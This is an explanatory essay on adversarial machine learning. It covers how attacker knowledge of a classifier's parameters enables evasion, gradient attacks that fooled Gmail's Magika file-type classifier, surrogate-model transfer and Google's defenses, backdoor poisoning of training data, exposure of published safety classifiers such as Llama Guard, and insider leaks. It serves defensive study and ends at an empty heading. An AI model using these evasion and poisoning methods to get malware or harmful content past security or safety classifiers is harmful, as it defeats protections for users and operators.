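# When attackers really know the classifier they attack

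## What an attacker can know about a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect inputs that people have already labeled, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Email providers use classifiers to filter junk mail, network operators to detect intrusions, and makers of biometric locks to check that a face or fingerprint belongs to the right person. All of these classifiers have opponents, such as a spammer who wants the filter to let her message through or an impostor who wants the fingerprint reader to accept her finger.

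The study of such opponents is called adversarial machine learning. Much of the research assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's structure (the type of program, the features it uses, the layers of a neural network) and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Adversarial Learning*, a critical review from Pennsylvania State University, that this assumption is reasonable in only two situations. The first is outside security, where a developer may use a classifier that anyone can obtain. The second is a security system attacked by an insider, such as an employee of the company that designed it. Whether they were right depends on what attackers of real systems knew, how they learned it, and how much it helped them.

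### A filter with two features

A very small classifier is enough to show what the knowledge is worth. Suppose a spam filter counts two things in each message: how often the word "prize" occurs, x₁, and how often the word "meeting" occurs, x₂. These counts are the filter's features, and nothing else in the message affects the result. The filter computes a score

g = 2·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ − 1

and labels the message spam if the score is above zero. The filter has three parameters: the two weights, 2 and −1.5, and the constant −1. In training, "prize" turned up mostly in spam and "meeting" mostly in ordinary mail, hence the signs. On graph paper, with one count on each axis, every message is a point, and the points where g equals zero form a straight line. That line is the decision boundary.

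A spammer has a message that contains "prize" three times, doesn't contain "meeting", and scores 5. If she knows the filter's three parameters, she can work out how to get past it without sending any test messages. Deleting one "prize" lowers the score by 2, and adding one "meeting" lowers it by 1.5. Two changes lower the score to 1 at best, so the message is still classified as spam. Three changes are enough. She can delete every "prize" (score −1), or delete two and add one "meeting" (score −0.5). Researchers use the term evasion for altering an input so that a classifier already in use gives the wrong answer.

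The same reasoning works geometrically for any number of features. The shortest path from a point to a linear boundary is parallel to the weight vector, and its length is the score divided by the length of that vector. Here that is 5/√(2² + 1.5²) = 5/2.5 = 2, and the nearest point on the boundary is (1.4, 1.2). Word counts must be whole numbers, so no message can sit exactly at that point, but the message with one "prize" and one "meeting" lies just past the boundary.

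Now suppose she knows the two features but not the weights. She can guess the signs of the weights, as most people could, but their sizes are harder to guess. Take a second filter that differs from the first only in the weight on "meeting", which is −0.5 instead of −1.5. It gives her original message the same score, 5, but it gives the altered message 0.5 and sends it to the junk folder. To get past both filters with only three changes, she must delete every "prize", which removes the advertisement. To keep one "prize", she has to add "meeting" more than once, and without the weights she can't tell how many times will be enough. If she doesn't know the features either, she may waste changes on words that neither filter counts. Evasion is still possible without this knowledge, but it is likely to take more changes and is less certain to work.

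Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) ran this calculation on real mail in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014. They trained linear spam filters on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000, using between 1,000 and 20,000 words as features. Each feature recorded only whether a word was present. An attacker who has the weights again does best by changing the words with the largest weights first, until the allowed number of changes runs out. With 30 to 50 words changed per message, depending on the filter, every spam email in the test passed as legitimate.

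They granted the attacker so much knowledge to help designers choose between filters. They compared eight filters, using two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes each. The eight performed almost alike without an attack, but under attack they failed at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly outlasted the rest. A designer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer it. In a test like this, assuming full knowledge helps measure how well filters withstand attack, whether or not any spammer has ever seen the weights.

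### Five components of knowledge

"Knowing the classifier" can mean several things, and Biggio and colleagues divided it into five components:

- the training data, here the marked emails;
- the feature set, here the fact that the filter counts "prize" and "meeting";
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces, for example a linear one;
- the decision function itself with its parameters, here the formula for g with its three numbers;
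- feedback, such as the categories that the classifier assigns to messages the attacker submits.

The components overlap. An attacker who knows the trained parameters can compute the classifier's answers herself, so neither the training data nor feedback from the classifier helps her further with evasion, as Biggio and colleagues note of their spammer. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an adversary with complete knowledge of the algorithm, the feature space and the data can construct the learned classifier exactly. An operator who guards the parameters closely may therefore still fail to keep them secret if everything that went into them is available elsewhere.

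Researchers often use a shorter vocabulary of boxes. Full or white-box knowledge means knowledge of the structure and all the parameters. Partial or grey-box knowledge covers some components but not the learned parameters. An attacker with black-box access knows nothing of the inside and can only submit inputs and see outputs. The boxes correspond to the five components roughly like this:

| Component | Full (white-box) | Partial (grey-box) | Black-box |
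|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | not needed for evasion | sometimes | no |
| Feature set | yes | usually | no |
| Learning algorithm and kind of function | yes | often | no |
| Decision function with parameters | yes | no | no |
| Feedback | not needed for evasion | sometimes | yes |

The middle column covers a wide range of attackers, and some attackers fit none of the three columns. Biggio and colleagues simulated an impostor facing a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. She knows whom she wants to impersonate and which two traits the system uses, but she doesn't know the decision function and gets no feedback, so she has less than black-box access. Yet at a setting where the system would normally accept one impostor in a thousand, it accepted about 10% of those who presented a perfect copy of the victim's face and about 70% of those who presented a perfect copy of the fingerprint.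 Perfect copies are a large assumption. The researchers used the victim's own matching scores instead of making fakes, and they concede that this may be too pessimistic. Still, the impostor relied on knowledge of the victim, which she could have obtained even if the classifier were kept secret.

In another simulation, the attacker had partial knowledge of a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. She knew the features (how often each byte value occurs in a packet) and the general type of classifier, but not the training data or the parameters, and she got no feedback. She inserted specially made packets into the traffic the system learned from. The simulation compared two versions of the system that differed in a single setting. The first performed worse than the second once her packets made up about 1% of the training data, while the second's performance hardly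 changed until they made up more than 30%. Her partial knowledge was therefore very useful against the first version but of little use against the second, and she could not tell in advance which one she faced.

### What would be the key?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers have long accepted the modern form of this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when the opponent knows everything about it except a secret key. Many people handle a widely used system, so sooner or later somebody sells it, loses it or takes it apart. A key can then be replaced quickly, without the delay and expense of replacing the whole design.

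Huang and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that she knows the encryption algorithm. They see somewhat more hope of keeping the features secret, but caution that many features are in common use and that an attacker can approximate unusual ones with simpler ones. They consider secrecy of the training data the most reasonable of the three assumptions, since user data is often separately protected. Even so, an attacker may know some of the training data, because a spammer contributes to a spam filter's training data by sending spam. They also warn that a threat model will be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker an unrealistic amount of information.

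None of this identifies which part of a classifier is the key. The learned parameters are a poor candidate, although they look like the natural one. A good cryptographic key is random and independent of the rest of the system, so knowing the full design without the key doesn't help an attacker. A classifier's weights come from the algorithm and the data, so anyone who trains a similar algorithm on similar mail should expect similar weights.

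A classifier's weights are also hard to replace with ones different enough to stop an attacker. If the owner of the two-word filter suspects a leak and retrains on mostly the same mail, the weight on "meeting" might move from −1.5 to −1.4. The spammer's altered message would then score −0.4 and still get through, whereas changing the key to a cipher would have shut her out completely. A classifier also has to accept inputs from strangers in normal use, so an attacker who can see its outputs learns a little about the boundary each time.

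Huang and colleagues consider a secret random component, such as a random starting state for training, which is closer to a real key. They caution that many starting states may lead to the same decision function, in which case the secret protects nothing. They knew of no strong security guarantee from this kind of randomness.

So the principle gives less guidance for classifiers than for ciphers. It is a warning against relying on unrealistic secrecy, but it doesn't determine which secrets a given operator can realistically keep, and the 2017 disagreement was about that question.

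### The claim of 2017

Miller and colleagues criticized four works. They wrote that three of them assume the attacker knows the classifier's structure and learned parameters: Huang and colleagues on attacks against spam filters, Papernot and colleagues (2016) on images of handwritten digits, and Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, on speech recognition. The fourth, by B. Miller and colleagues (2014), assumes still more.

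The description fits the work on digits, at least as Miller and colleagues present it. In that work, the attacker uses a deep neural network's structure and parameter values to work out relatively small changes that push an image across the network's decision boundary.

The assumption that the attacker knows the classifier fits the spam attacks much less well. In the best-known attack, the attacker sends the victim messages full of ordinary words, the filter trains on them as spam, and legitimate mail containing the same words starts to land in the junk folder. Huang and colleagues reasonably assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, because the filter, SpamBayes, was open source. But the crudest version of the attack requires knowing only the victim's language, and a version aimed at one particular email worked with a guess at half of its words. Neither version requires knowing the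 scores that the victim's own copy of the filter has learned.

Their second case study, on a system that monitors a network for abnormal traffic, compares attackers with three levels of information. One knows nothing about the traffic, one can see the volume on a single link, and one knows the present and future traffic on every link. They call the last level impossible to achieve and include it to find the limits of the method. The attacker who saw one link raised her evasion rate from under 4% to 28% by adding 10% to the average traffic. Because the study varies what the attacker knows, the criticism that their work takes full knowledge for granted fits it poorly.

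The criticism is half right about the hidden voice commands. Carlini and colleagues tried to make sounds that a device would recognize as commands but a person nearby would take for noise, and they tested two separate assumptions about what the attacker knows. In the black-box part, the target was Google's speech recognition on two phones, and the attacker could only play sounds and observe how the phone interpreted them. The phones correctly interpreted 60% of the disguised commands, against 85% of normal ones. However, human listeners understood about 41% of the disguised commands, and they understood one of the three phrases better in its disguised version than in its normal one.

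In the white-box part, the attacker knew all the algorithms and parameters of the target, an open-source speech recogniser called CMU Sphinx. Sphinx recognised a disguised command in 82 of 100 plays. One of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning.

It is hard to tell how much of the drop from 41% comprehension to almost none came from full knowledge of the recogniser, because the two parts also differed in other ways. They used different recognisers, and the white-box commands came from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room, while the phones lay about three metres away with background noise. The first white-box attempt used the parameters only to carry out the black-box method more precisely, and it did no better than that method. The improvement came when the researchers built the sounds around Sphinx's internal model of speech.

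An attacker could get the parameters because Sphinx's developers had made them available to anyone. The white-box half of the study is therefore close to the first of the two situations in which Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker has full knowledge, a public-domain classifier used outside security. By "public-domain" they mean that anyone can obtain the classifier's structure and parameters, and they are not referring to copyright. "Outside security" fits less well, because although Sphinx wasn't built for security, a voice assistant or desktop program that runs on it will carry out commands, some of which do harm.

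The fourth work concerns active learning, a form of training in which the program picks unmarked examples for a person, the "oracle", to mark. The program typically picks the examples closest to its current boundary, where it is least certain, so an attacker can plant misleading examples there. According to Miller and colleagues, B. Miller's attacker knows the exact classifier after every round of marking. She also knows the true joint distribution of features and categories, that is, how probable every combination of features is in each category.

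Miller and colleagues' strongest argument is against the second assumption, that the attacker knows the true distribution of the data. Anyone who knows it can derive the best possible classifier without training data. The test problem they reuse from the 2014 work shows this. It has two features and two equally likely categories, whose examples scatter in identical round clouds about the points (2, 0) and (−2, 0). At any point, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is 4x₁. This is zero where x₁ is zero, so the best boundary is the vertical axis. A real developer has only a finite sample and must estimate the boundary from it. The developer's employees have no more information than that, so Miller and colleagues call the assumption wholly unrealistic even for an insider.

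They then set the distribution aside and consider knowledge of the classifier alone. They find it reasonable to assume this knowledge in two situations, with a public-domain classifier in a non-security setting and with an insider in a security setting. Their example of other cases is biometric authentication, which guards access to sensitive or restricted resources. There, they write, "there is zero incentive to publicize many details of the authentication system."

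An attacker's knowledge of a classifier can go out of date. If the classifier changes after every round of marking, an outsider might have to probe it intensively in the short time between rounds to find the new boundary. The number of probes she needs also grows with the number of features. B. Miller's example has two features, whereas problems with documents or images may have tens or hundreds of thousands.

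In their own experiments, however, Miller and colleagues gave the attacker the training examples and the current boundary in every round. They withheld the true distribution, and the oracle always labelled examples correctly. The attack still slowed learning, briefly in the two-feature problem and much more in distinguishing handwritten fives from sixes, where the features were 784 pixels. Their remedy, a program that does not always pick the example nearest the boundary, largely defeated the attack. Giving the attacker the boundary to test a defence does not contradict their claim about what attackers know in practice, but it shows that even critics of this assumption find it hard to give up.

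### No incentive to publish

An attacker can learn about a classifier even if its operator publishes nothing. She may bribe an employee, or buy the product and read the parameters from her own copy by running its software under a debugger or dismantling its hardware. She may also train a substitute on similar data or find a leaked file. The argument about biometrics rests on what operators have reason to publish, so it is persuasive only about publication. A bank gains nothing by publishing the parameters of its face matcher, but that has little bearing on whether an attacker can learn about it in these other ways.

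In the same review, Miller and colleagues discuss at least one such route, which is to reconstruct a classifier from its answers to queries. In the work they examine, this took a relatively modest number of queries, perhaps ten thousand or more. They reply that the attacker drew her queries at random, and that an operator who checks will easily spot random queries because they look nothing like legitimate inputs. Their argument holds only if the operator checks and the attacker fails to make her queries look ordinary. Their discussion of insiders already covers a bribed employee. A customer who takes apart her own copy of the software is harder to place, since she is not an insider and has not broken into anything.

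The claim also assumes that companies have an incentive to keep parameters secret, at least for security systems. But a company may have reasons to publish them that outweigh the risk, such as attracting outside developers to its software. The most direct test is therefore a security product whose maker published the parameters, such as Google's file-type classifier, which Gmail uses.

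## Gmail's file-type classifier: published parameters in a security product

Gmail scans attachments for malware. Its most thorough scanners each specialize in one kind of file, such as PDF documents or Windows programs, and running all of them on every attachment would take too much computing power. Gmail therefore has to identify the file type before it can choose a scanner. The file's name is unreliable because the sender can change it, so Gmail also examines the contents. One program it uses for this is a neural network called Magika.

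In *Magika* (2024), Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues describe how they trained Google's classifier of the same name on 24 million files to distinguish 113 file types. Magika reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and from these 1,536 bytes it computes a probability for each type. Because it reads so little, it takes only about six milliseconds per file on an ordinary processor. On 1.2 million test files, its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed files and false matches, was 99%. The best older tool, which relies on handwritten patterns, scored 88%, counting only the types it supports.

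Google released Magika in February 2024 under a license that lets anyone use it, and outsiders could download the learned parameters. Fratantonio and colleagues wanted more people to adopt the tool and help improve it. They were also discussing its use in Visual Studio Code, a code editor that has to recognize programming languages for reasons unrelated to security. In the release announcement on its blog, Google (2024) wrote that Magika was already routing files from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing to the company's security scanners.

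Magika was therefore a public-domain classifier inside a security product, which was not one of the two cases that Miller and colleagues considered realistic. Their remark about incentives in biometric authentication doesn't apply to a component with many uses, because the benefits of publishing come from all of those uses and the risk comes from only a few.

### Why the wrong file type helps an attacker

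*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker could do with the published parameters. According to the paper, Gmail first runs a quick check for traits of known malware. If that finds nothing, Gmail uses Magika and some simpler file-type checks to choose a specialized scanner, which looks for more elaborate malware in one type of file. A scanner built for Windows programs is likely to miss malicious code in a PDF, so an attacker who makes Magika mistake her PDF for a Windows program can avoid the PDF scanner without knowing how it works.

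Publishing Magika gives attackers full knowledge of Gmail's classifier only if Gmail runs the published version. Google didn't settle this in its announcement, and it could have kept a different version for itself. Nasr and colleagues guessed that the two were the same. They then sent "several samples" through Gmail, with Google's permission, and found that Gmail's version behaved much like the published one.

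That test is weak on its own, because two networks that are both right 99% of the time will agree on nearly every ordinary file, whether or not they share parameters. Altered files are a better test. Later in the same study, files with ten bytes changed to fool one copy of Magika fooled a separately trained copy only 35% of the time. If Gmail had been running a separately trained copy, the chance of three such files all fooling it would have been about 4% (0.35³, treating the files as independent). Nasr and colleagues don't report how many samples they sent or what kind.

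The researchers had better evidence than an outsider could get that Gmail's copy of Magika matched the published one. Seven of the ten had co-written the original Magika paper, and they say the two copies had identical parameters when they disclosed the attack to Google. An outsider would have had to rely on a few test messages, or build an attack on the published copy and see whether it worked.

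### Five bytes, or thirteen

The attack follows the same logic as the spammer's attack on the two-word filter, where she read from the weights which word to change. In a neural network, the influence of one byte depends on all the others, so no single weight shows which byte to change. But anyone with the parameters can compute the gradient, a list of how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in each input. The attacker changes an influential byte, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the classification changes.

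Nasr and colleagues tried this on 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of them, though they didn't check whether the altered files would still open. In a second experiment, on seven common formats, they allowed only changes that left a file valid and needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. With no limit on the number of changes, the attack succeeded on every file type. Changing either five or 13 bytes would give an attacker little trouble, but the two experiments used different mixes of files, so the gap between these numbers is only a rough measure of how much harder the validity requirement makes the attack.

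Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, even one of several megabytes, so a five-byte change alters about 0.3% of its input, which is in line with attacks on other classifiers. The number of bytes changed is a poor guide to the effort an attack takes. An altered photograph has to look normal to a person, whereas malware only has to run, so an attacker who needs to change a thousand bytes may well be able to do so. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number mainly to compare defenses.

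The 90% refers to Magika alone. For Gmail as a whole, the researchers report a proof of concept in which they sent one malicious PDF to a second account of their own and Gmail delivered it. They also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, some of which follow fixed rules, and Magika's parameters didn't help with those. One delivered file shows that the weakness could matter in practice, but it doesn't give a success rate for the whole system.

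The researchers also do not report that any criminal had used the method. They concede that real attackers have very rarely computed gradients against a working product, usually because something easier was available. But they argue that Magika was an exception, because fooling a small network whose parameters are public takes much less work than writing malware that a specialized scanner can't recognize.

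### Secret copies of a public model

Google couldn't take back the copies that people had downloaded, but it could run something in Gmail that differed from what it had published. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to do that. They call the attacker in these tests "black-box", but she has partial knowledge, as defined in the first section. She has Magika's architecture and training code, can collect files similar to Google's, and knows which defense Google has chosen. She lacks the deployed parameters and whatever else Google keeps secret.

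Such an attacker can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the one she can't see, and use it to work out her changes to a file. If the altered file also fools the real target, the attack has transferred. The researchers simulated this attack using surrogates they trained on about 20 million files from two public sources, the code-hosting site GitHub and the malware-analysis service VirusTotal.

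The simplest defense is to retrain Magika and keep the new copy private. Training starts from random numbers and takes the files in random order, so a second run on the same data produces different parameters. An attacker who trained one similar network as a surrogate fooled such a copy 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, while an attacker with the deployed model's parameters fooled that model 90% of the time by changing five. The difference is a fair estimate of how much the exact parameters helped an attacker who could already train surrogates but trained only one.

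More surrogates reduced that advantage. The attacker looks for changes that fool all of her surrogates at once before trying them on the target. The spammer who was unsure of the weight on "meeting" could do the same, since deleting every "prize" got her past both filters. Changes that work against many plausible versions exploit what those versions share, and networks trained on similar files share a lot. In the Magika tests, even one additional surrogate helped the attacker noticeably, and with many the success rate approached that of an attack on the known parameters. The networks were similar enough to support Huang and colleagues' doubts about secret random starting states.

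Changing the architecture of the private copy worked somewhat better. When the researchers varied the number and size of the network's layers, an attacker with one surrogate of the wrong design had to change more bytes. She could improve her chances by training surrogates of many designs. Nasr and colleagues are more cautious here than with plain retraining, and say that even training many surrogates can't guarantee the attacker success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

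Google could also have its private copy read different bytes. The network would still receive 1,536 bytes from three parts of the file, but Google would secretly shift each part by up to a few hundred bytes and vary its length. An attacker with a single surrogate did much worse against this version. However, the researchers raised the success rate above 90% with ensembles of up to 4,096 surrogates trained with random shifts. Many wrong guesses about the shift are nearly right, since a 512-byte slice that starts 100 bytes too early still contains 412 of the correct bytes. An attacker who first narrowed down the shifts by sending test files and observing the results needed less computing to succeed.

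How much protection this gives depends on the attacker's budget. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original Magika in just under seven days on one desktop machine with a single graphics card. If each surrogate took as long, training 4,096 of them on that machine would take about 77 years. The actual time may be much shorter, because the original was already very accurate after the first few of its thirty passes through the data, and an attacker with money can rent many machines. But training the surrogates still takes far more effort than downloading a file, which was all an attacker had to do to get the published parameters.

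One defense, adversarial training, relied less on secrecy than on making the network harder to fool. Developers add altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Nasr and colleagues trained private copies of the network on files they had altered to fool the public version. The copies withstood small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training covered ten-byte changes, and below 90% when it covered fifteen. Google runs Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week, so if the test results carried over, a two-point loss would mean billions more mistakes a week. A determined attacker could also train her surrogates in the same way.

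### Making the public copy misleading

The next defense came from work on a related problem. Companies often keep a large model on their servers and put a compressed version of it on customers' phones. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) tested 19 pairs of image classifiers to see whether the small model helps an attacker fool the large one. An attacker who had the small model needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many queries to fool the large one. In some pairs, images altered to fool the small model always fooled the large one too.

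They define the harm from publishing as the attacker's chance of success when she has the published model and can query the private one, minus her chance when she can only query. If the company trained the published model from scratch, with other data and another design, the difference would be zero, because the attacker could have trained such a model herself. This definition is useful for Magika too, since it separates the harm done by publishing from weaknesses the classifier would have had anyway. It also sets a more modest goal for the defender, who only has to avoid making the private model easier to attack, rather than make it robust.

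Training everything twice is expensive, and a small model built from scratch is usually less accurate. Hong and colleagues therefore proposed similarity unpairing. The company starts from its trained model and continues training the version it will publish, with the aim of minimizing

classification error + λ × gradient similarity

where the similarity term measures how closely the gradients of the public and private models agree, and the number λ sets how much that matters relative to accuracy. The published model still classifies well, but its gradients point an attacker toward changes that are less likely to work on the private one. In their image experiments this cut transfer by 50 to 80%.

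Unpairing Magika helped against an attacker who used only the published copy, and it barely affected accuracy. But an attacker who knew about the method produced further unpaired versions of the published model and searched for changes that fooled all of them, which sharply reduced the number of bytes she needed for a 90% success rate. Unpairing also works best if the company does it before the first release, because anyone who had kept the original Magika would still have a surrogate with unaltered gradients.

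### A secret key in front of the network

The defense Google adopted uses a secret key to scramble the 1,536 bytes before they reach the network. A program divides the bytes into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data by repeating a sequence of substitutions and mixing steps. Ordinary AES repeats the sequence at least ten times, but Gmail's version runs it once. Google trained the private network on bytes scrambled this way.

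One round is a compromise. After full encryption, two nearly identical files would look unrelated and the network would have almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy fell as the researchers added rounds. A single round leaves enough regularity, partly because the program scrambles each block separately. A block that occurs in many PDFs comes out the same each time, so the network can learn to recognize its scrambled form. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tried a mode of AES in which each block also depends on the one before it. The single round adds less than a millionth of a second per file.

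They tested the key against an attacker who trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key and random start, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attacker succeeded 20% of the time. The surrogates may account for only part of that success, because changing many bytes at random also causes some misclassifications.

The key fits Kerckhoffs's principle far better than the learned parameters do. An attacker may know the architecture, the training method, the kind of data and that Google scrambles the input with one round of AES. She still knows nothing about the key, because Google can choose it at random. She could get close to the shifted slices by guessing, but an AES key has at least 128 bits, and a random guess will get about half of them wrong. There are so many possible keys that 512 or even 4,096 surrogates cover practically none of them.

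Gmail's defense resembles conventional cryptography only in part. Its network is trained to read files under one particular key, so changing the key means retraining the network. Training the original Magika took about a week on one machine, which is easy for Google but slower than changing a password. Cryptographers have also spent decades attacking full AES, whereas the evidence for putting a single round in front of a neural network comes from one set of experiments. The strongest attacker in the key experiment had an eighth as many surrogates as the strongest attacker in the shifted-slice test, so the comparison between the two defenses is not quite even.

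Nasr and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the defense. An attacker who obtains the key and the private parameters has full knowledge again and can succeed. An attacker can also succeed without surrogates by trying a great many files on the deployed system to find errors, which they found more effective than transfer against the keyed version. They don't claim to stop attacks that start from models unrelated to Magika. They confirmed that the altered malware in their proof of concept still did its harm, but didn't confirm this for other files. They also doubt that the key would work as well for every task. File types differ so much that a network can distinguish them even after scrambling, but a task that depends on subtler patterns might lose too much accuracy.

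Within those limits, Nasr and colleagues conclude that the published version no longer gives an attacker any advantage against the private one. Google deployed the keyed classifier in Gmail, and they say that none of the attacks they describe still work there. Someone who downloads Magika today gets only partial knowledge of Gmail's classifier, whereas before the change they would have had full knowledge. Google could make the change without withdrawing the public version, and the researchers count the outside research that open release allows as a benefit. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk is part of the wider debate about disclosure.

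### Published components in other products

The key protects Gmail's copy but not an operator who installs the public package and uses it unchanged. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that the classifier is downloaded more than a million times a month and now covers over 200 file types. The project page for Google's *Magika* lists VirusTotal among the services that have integrated it and states that Google gives no warranty of its quality. Downloads are a poor measure of security use, because one company may download the package thousands of times through automatic updates and many programmers want it only to sort files. But any security product that runs the public version gives attackers the same knowledge of the classifier that Gmail's attackers used to have.

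Many developers download a published encoder, a network already trained to turn an image or other input into a list of numbers, and train their own classifier on top of it. They may also fine-tune (adjust) the encoder. The finished classifier is private, but much of it comes from a public source. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) treats this as the normal situation for image classifiers. It assumes that attackers can download the encoder from a public platform and use it to make altered images that fool classifiers built on it, even after fine-tuning. This assumption does not show how many products are exposed.

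*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) raises the same concern about classifiers of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Its attacker has the public encoder but cannot query the private classifier fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning may preserve part of how the encoder represents its input, so changes that disrupt the encoder may also disrupt the classifier. The paper concludes that keeping the fine-tuned parameters private "does not necessarily prevent" such attacks. One popular encoder can therefore expose many unrelated products. The setup resembles Google's test with a privately retrained Magika, but that retraining started from random parameters. Starting from the public parameters, as the developer does here, probably leaves the public and private models more alike.

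Developers can also download complete content-safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which label text as harmful or acceptable. A company that uses one unchanged is in the same position as Gmail before it added the key, if an attacker can find out which classifier the company uses. Google had announced which classifier Gmail used. If a company doesn't disclose this, the attacker has to guess among the published models and test her guesses. If the company has also fine-tuned its model, even a correct guess gives her only partial knowledge of it.

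## Insiders: staff and customers who leak a model

The key in front of Gmail's classifier doesn't protect it from a Google engineer who can read both the key and the private parameters, or from anyone she gives them to. She is an insider, someone with authorized access to the classifier. The 2017 review accepted that an insider may have full knowledge of a security system.

Insiders differ in what they can see and in what they do with it. An employee may attack the classifier herself, sell what she knows, or publish it. A customer's employee may leak a copy that the customer obtained legitimately. Someone who handles appeals against suspended accounts may know a lot about which behavior triggers a suspension without having seen the model's weights. In most documented cases, insiders leaked much less than full knowledge of the classifier.

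### Employees who attack and employees who sell

An employee who wants to attack a classifier may not need to know its parameters. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a review, describes attacks that plant a "backdoor" during training. The attacker adds examples that share a harmless-looking pattern, such as a pair of glasses on a face, and labels them all as one category. The trained classifier then assigns that category whenever it sees the pattern and otherwise works normally. The attacker needs genuine examples and a way to add altered ones to the training data. An employee who maintains that data already has both. Knowing the classifier would mainly help the employee choose a pattern that requires fewer altered examples and attracts less attention.

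In 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against six people over bribes to Amazon employees and contractors. Prosecutors alleged that insiders used their access to suspend the accounts of competing sellers, which required no knowledge of any algorithm. The insiders also allegedly leaked confidential algorithms and operating procedures behind Amazon's search engine, product reviews and enforcement. According to the newspaper The Columbian, the indictment alleged that clients used information about the review-ranking algorithm to order fake reviews tailored to raise their products in search results.

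The allegations describe algorithms and procedures, which suggests that the buyers learned the structure of these systems but not their trained parameters. The structure may have been enough. The spammer in the two-word filter example needed the weights only because she wanted to change her message as little as possible, whereas someone who orders fake reviews can give them plenty of every quality the algorithm rewards.

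An insider who sells a model has to find a buyer, which can expose him, a risk he avoids if he publishes it anonymously. In 2015 an employee of Yandex, the Russian search company, tried to sell the code of its search engine for about $29,000, according to The Next Web's *Yandex employee sentenced to 2 years* (2015). He advertised on hacking forums, Softpedia reported, and Russian security agents arrested him. No sale had gone through, and he received a two-year suspended sentence.

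### Yandex's search code

On January 25, 2023, someone posted a large amount of Yandex's source code online. Yandex told reporters that it had not been hacked and blamed a former employee, according to TechRadar's *Yandex denies it was hacked, says rogue employee to blame for breach*. Six days after the leak, Yandex (2023) publicly confirmed that the code was its own and announced an investigation, but didn't accuse anyone. The claim that an insider was responsible therefore rests mostly on the company's word.

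The code that attracted the most attention ranks search results. Like a classifier, it computes a score from features, and site owners have the same reason to manipulate it that spammers have to manipulate a filter. Search Engine Land's *Yandex scrapes Google and other SEO learnings from the source code leak* counted 17,854 features and found weights in the code for 257 of them, about 1.4%. For example, advertising on a page had a weight of about −0.25, and a resemblance between the search query and the site's domain name had one of about 0.56.

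A site owner can read these weights just as the spammer read hers, but they probably only select pages for a later stage, where a machine-learning system called MatrixNet ranks them again. The leak revealed much of the system's structure, but most of MatrixNet's parameters seem to have stayed secret. MediaPost's *Yandex Source Code Leaked, Racial Slurs Found In Document* cites an engineer, Arseniy Shestakov, who found no trained models in the leak "with some exceptions." A few models evidently did leak, since Search Engine Journal reported that another analyst had loaded some of Yandex's models onto his own computer.

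The leak did not include Yandex's anti-spam rules, the part most like a security classifier, but it did reveal some of Yandex's protection against manipulation. The ranking code set upper limits for 315 features, and Yandex treated a page that exceeded one as over-optimized, meaning that its owner had tried too hard to raise its ranking. An owner who knows the limits can keep a page just under them.

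How long the knowledge stayed valid is less clear. According to Techzine, the files dated from February 2022, so they were eleven months old when they appeared. Yandex said the code was outdated, differed from the version in use, and included parts that had never been in operation. The company had an interest in playing down the leak, but its claim is plausible. Still, different parts of the code probably went out of date at different rates. Retraining can change every weight at once, but engineers are unlikely to replace thousands of features together. Even an old weight may be close enough to be useful, as with the retrained spam filter.

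### A customer's copy of a language model

When a customer runs a model on its own computers, the maker usually has to hand over the parameters, and the customer's employees become insiders too. Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted the files of an unknown language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said a few days later that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked them. He said the files were a watermarked copy of an old Mistral model that had been quantized, meaning its parameters had been rounded so that it could run on smaller computers.

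This leak exposed both the model's structure and its parameters. The rounding probably makes little difference to an attacker, who can allow for it by changing her input slightly more than is needed to fool the leaked copy. A watermark may help the maker find out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't reduce what anyone can learn from the files. This model produces text and isn't a classifier, but a classifier installed on customers' computers could leak in the same way.

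Mensch called the model old, but The Decoder reported that in early user tests it equaled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model that Mistral had released openly. The copy's value to an attacker depended on which model her target used. She would have had nearly full knowledge if the target was a customer who still used the old model. If the target used a newer Mistral model, the copy would have been only a surrogate, and how well attacks built on it transferred would have depended on how much the two models had in common.

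### A firewall's source code

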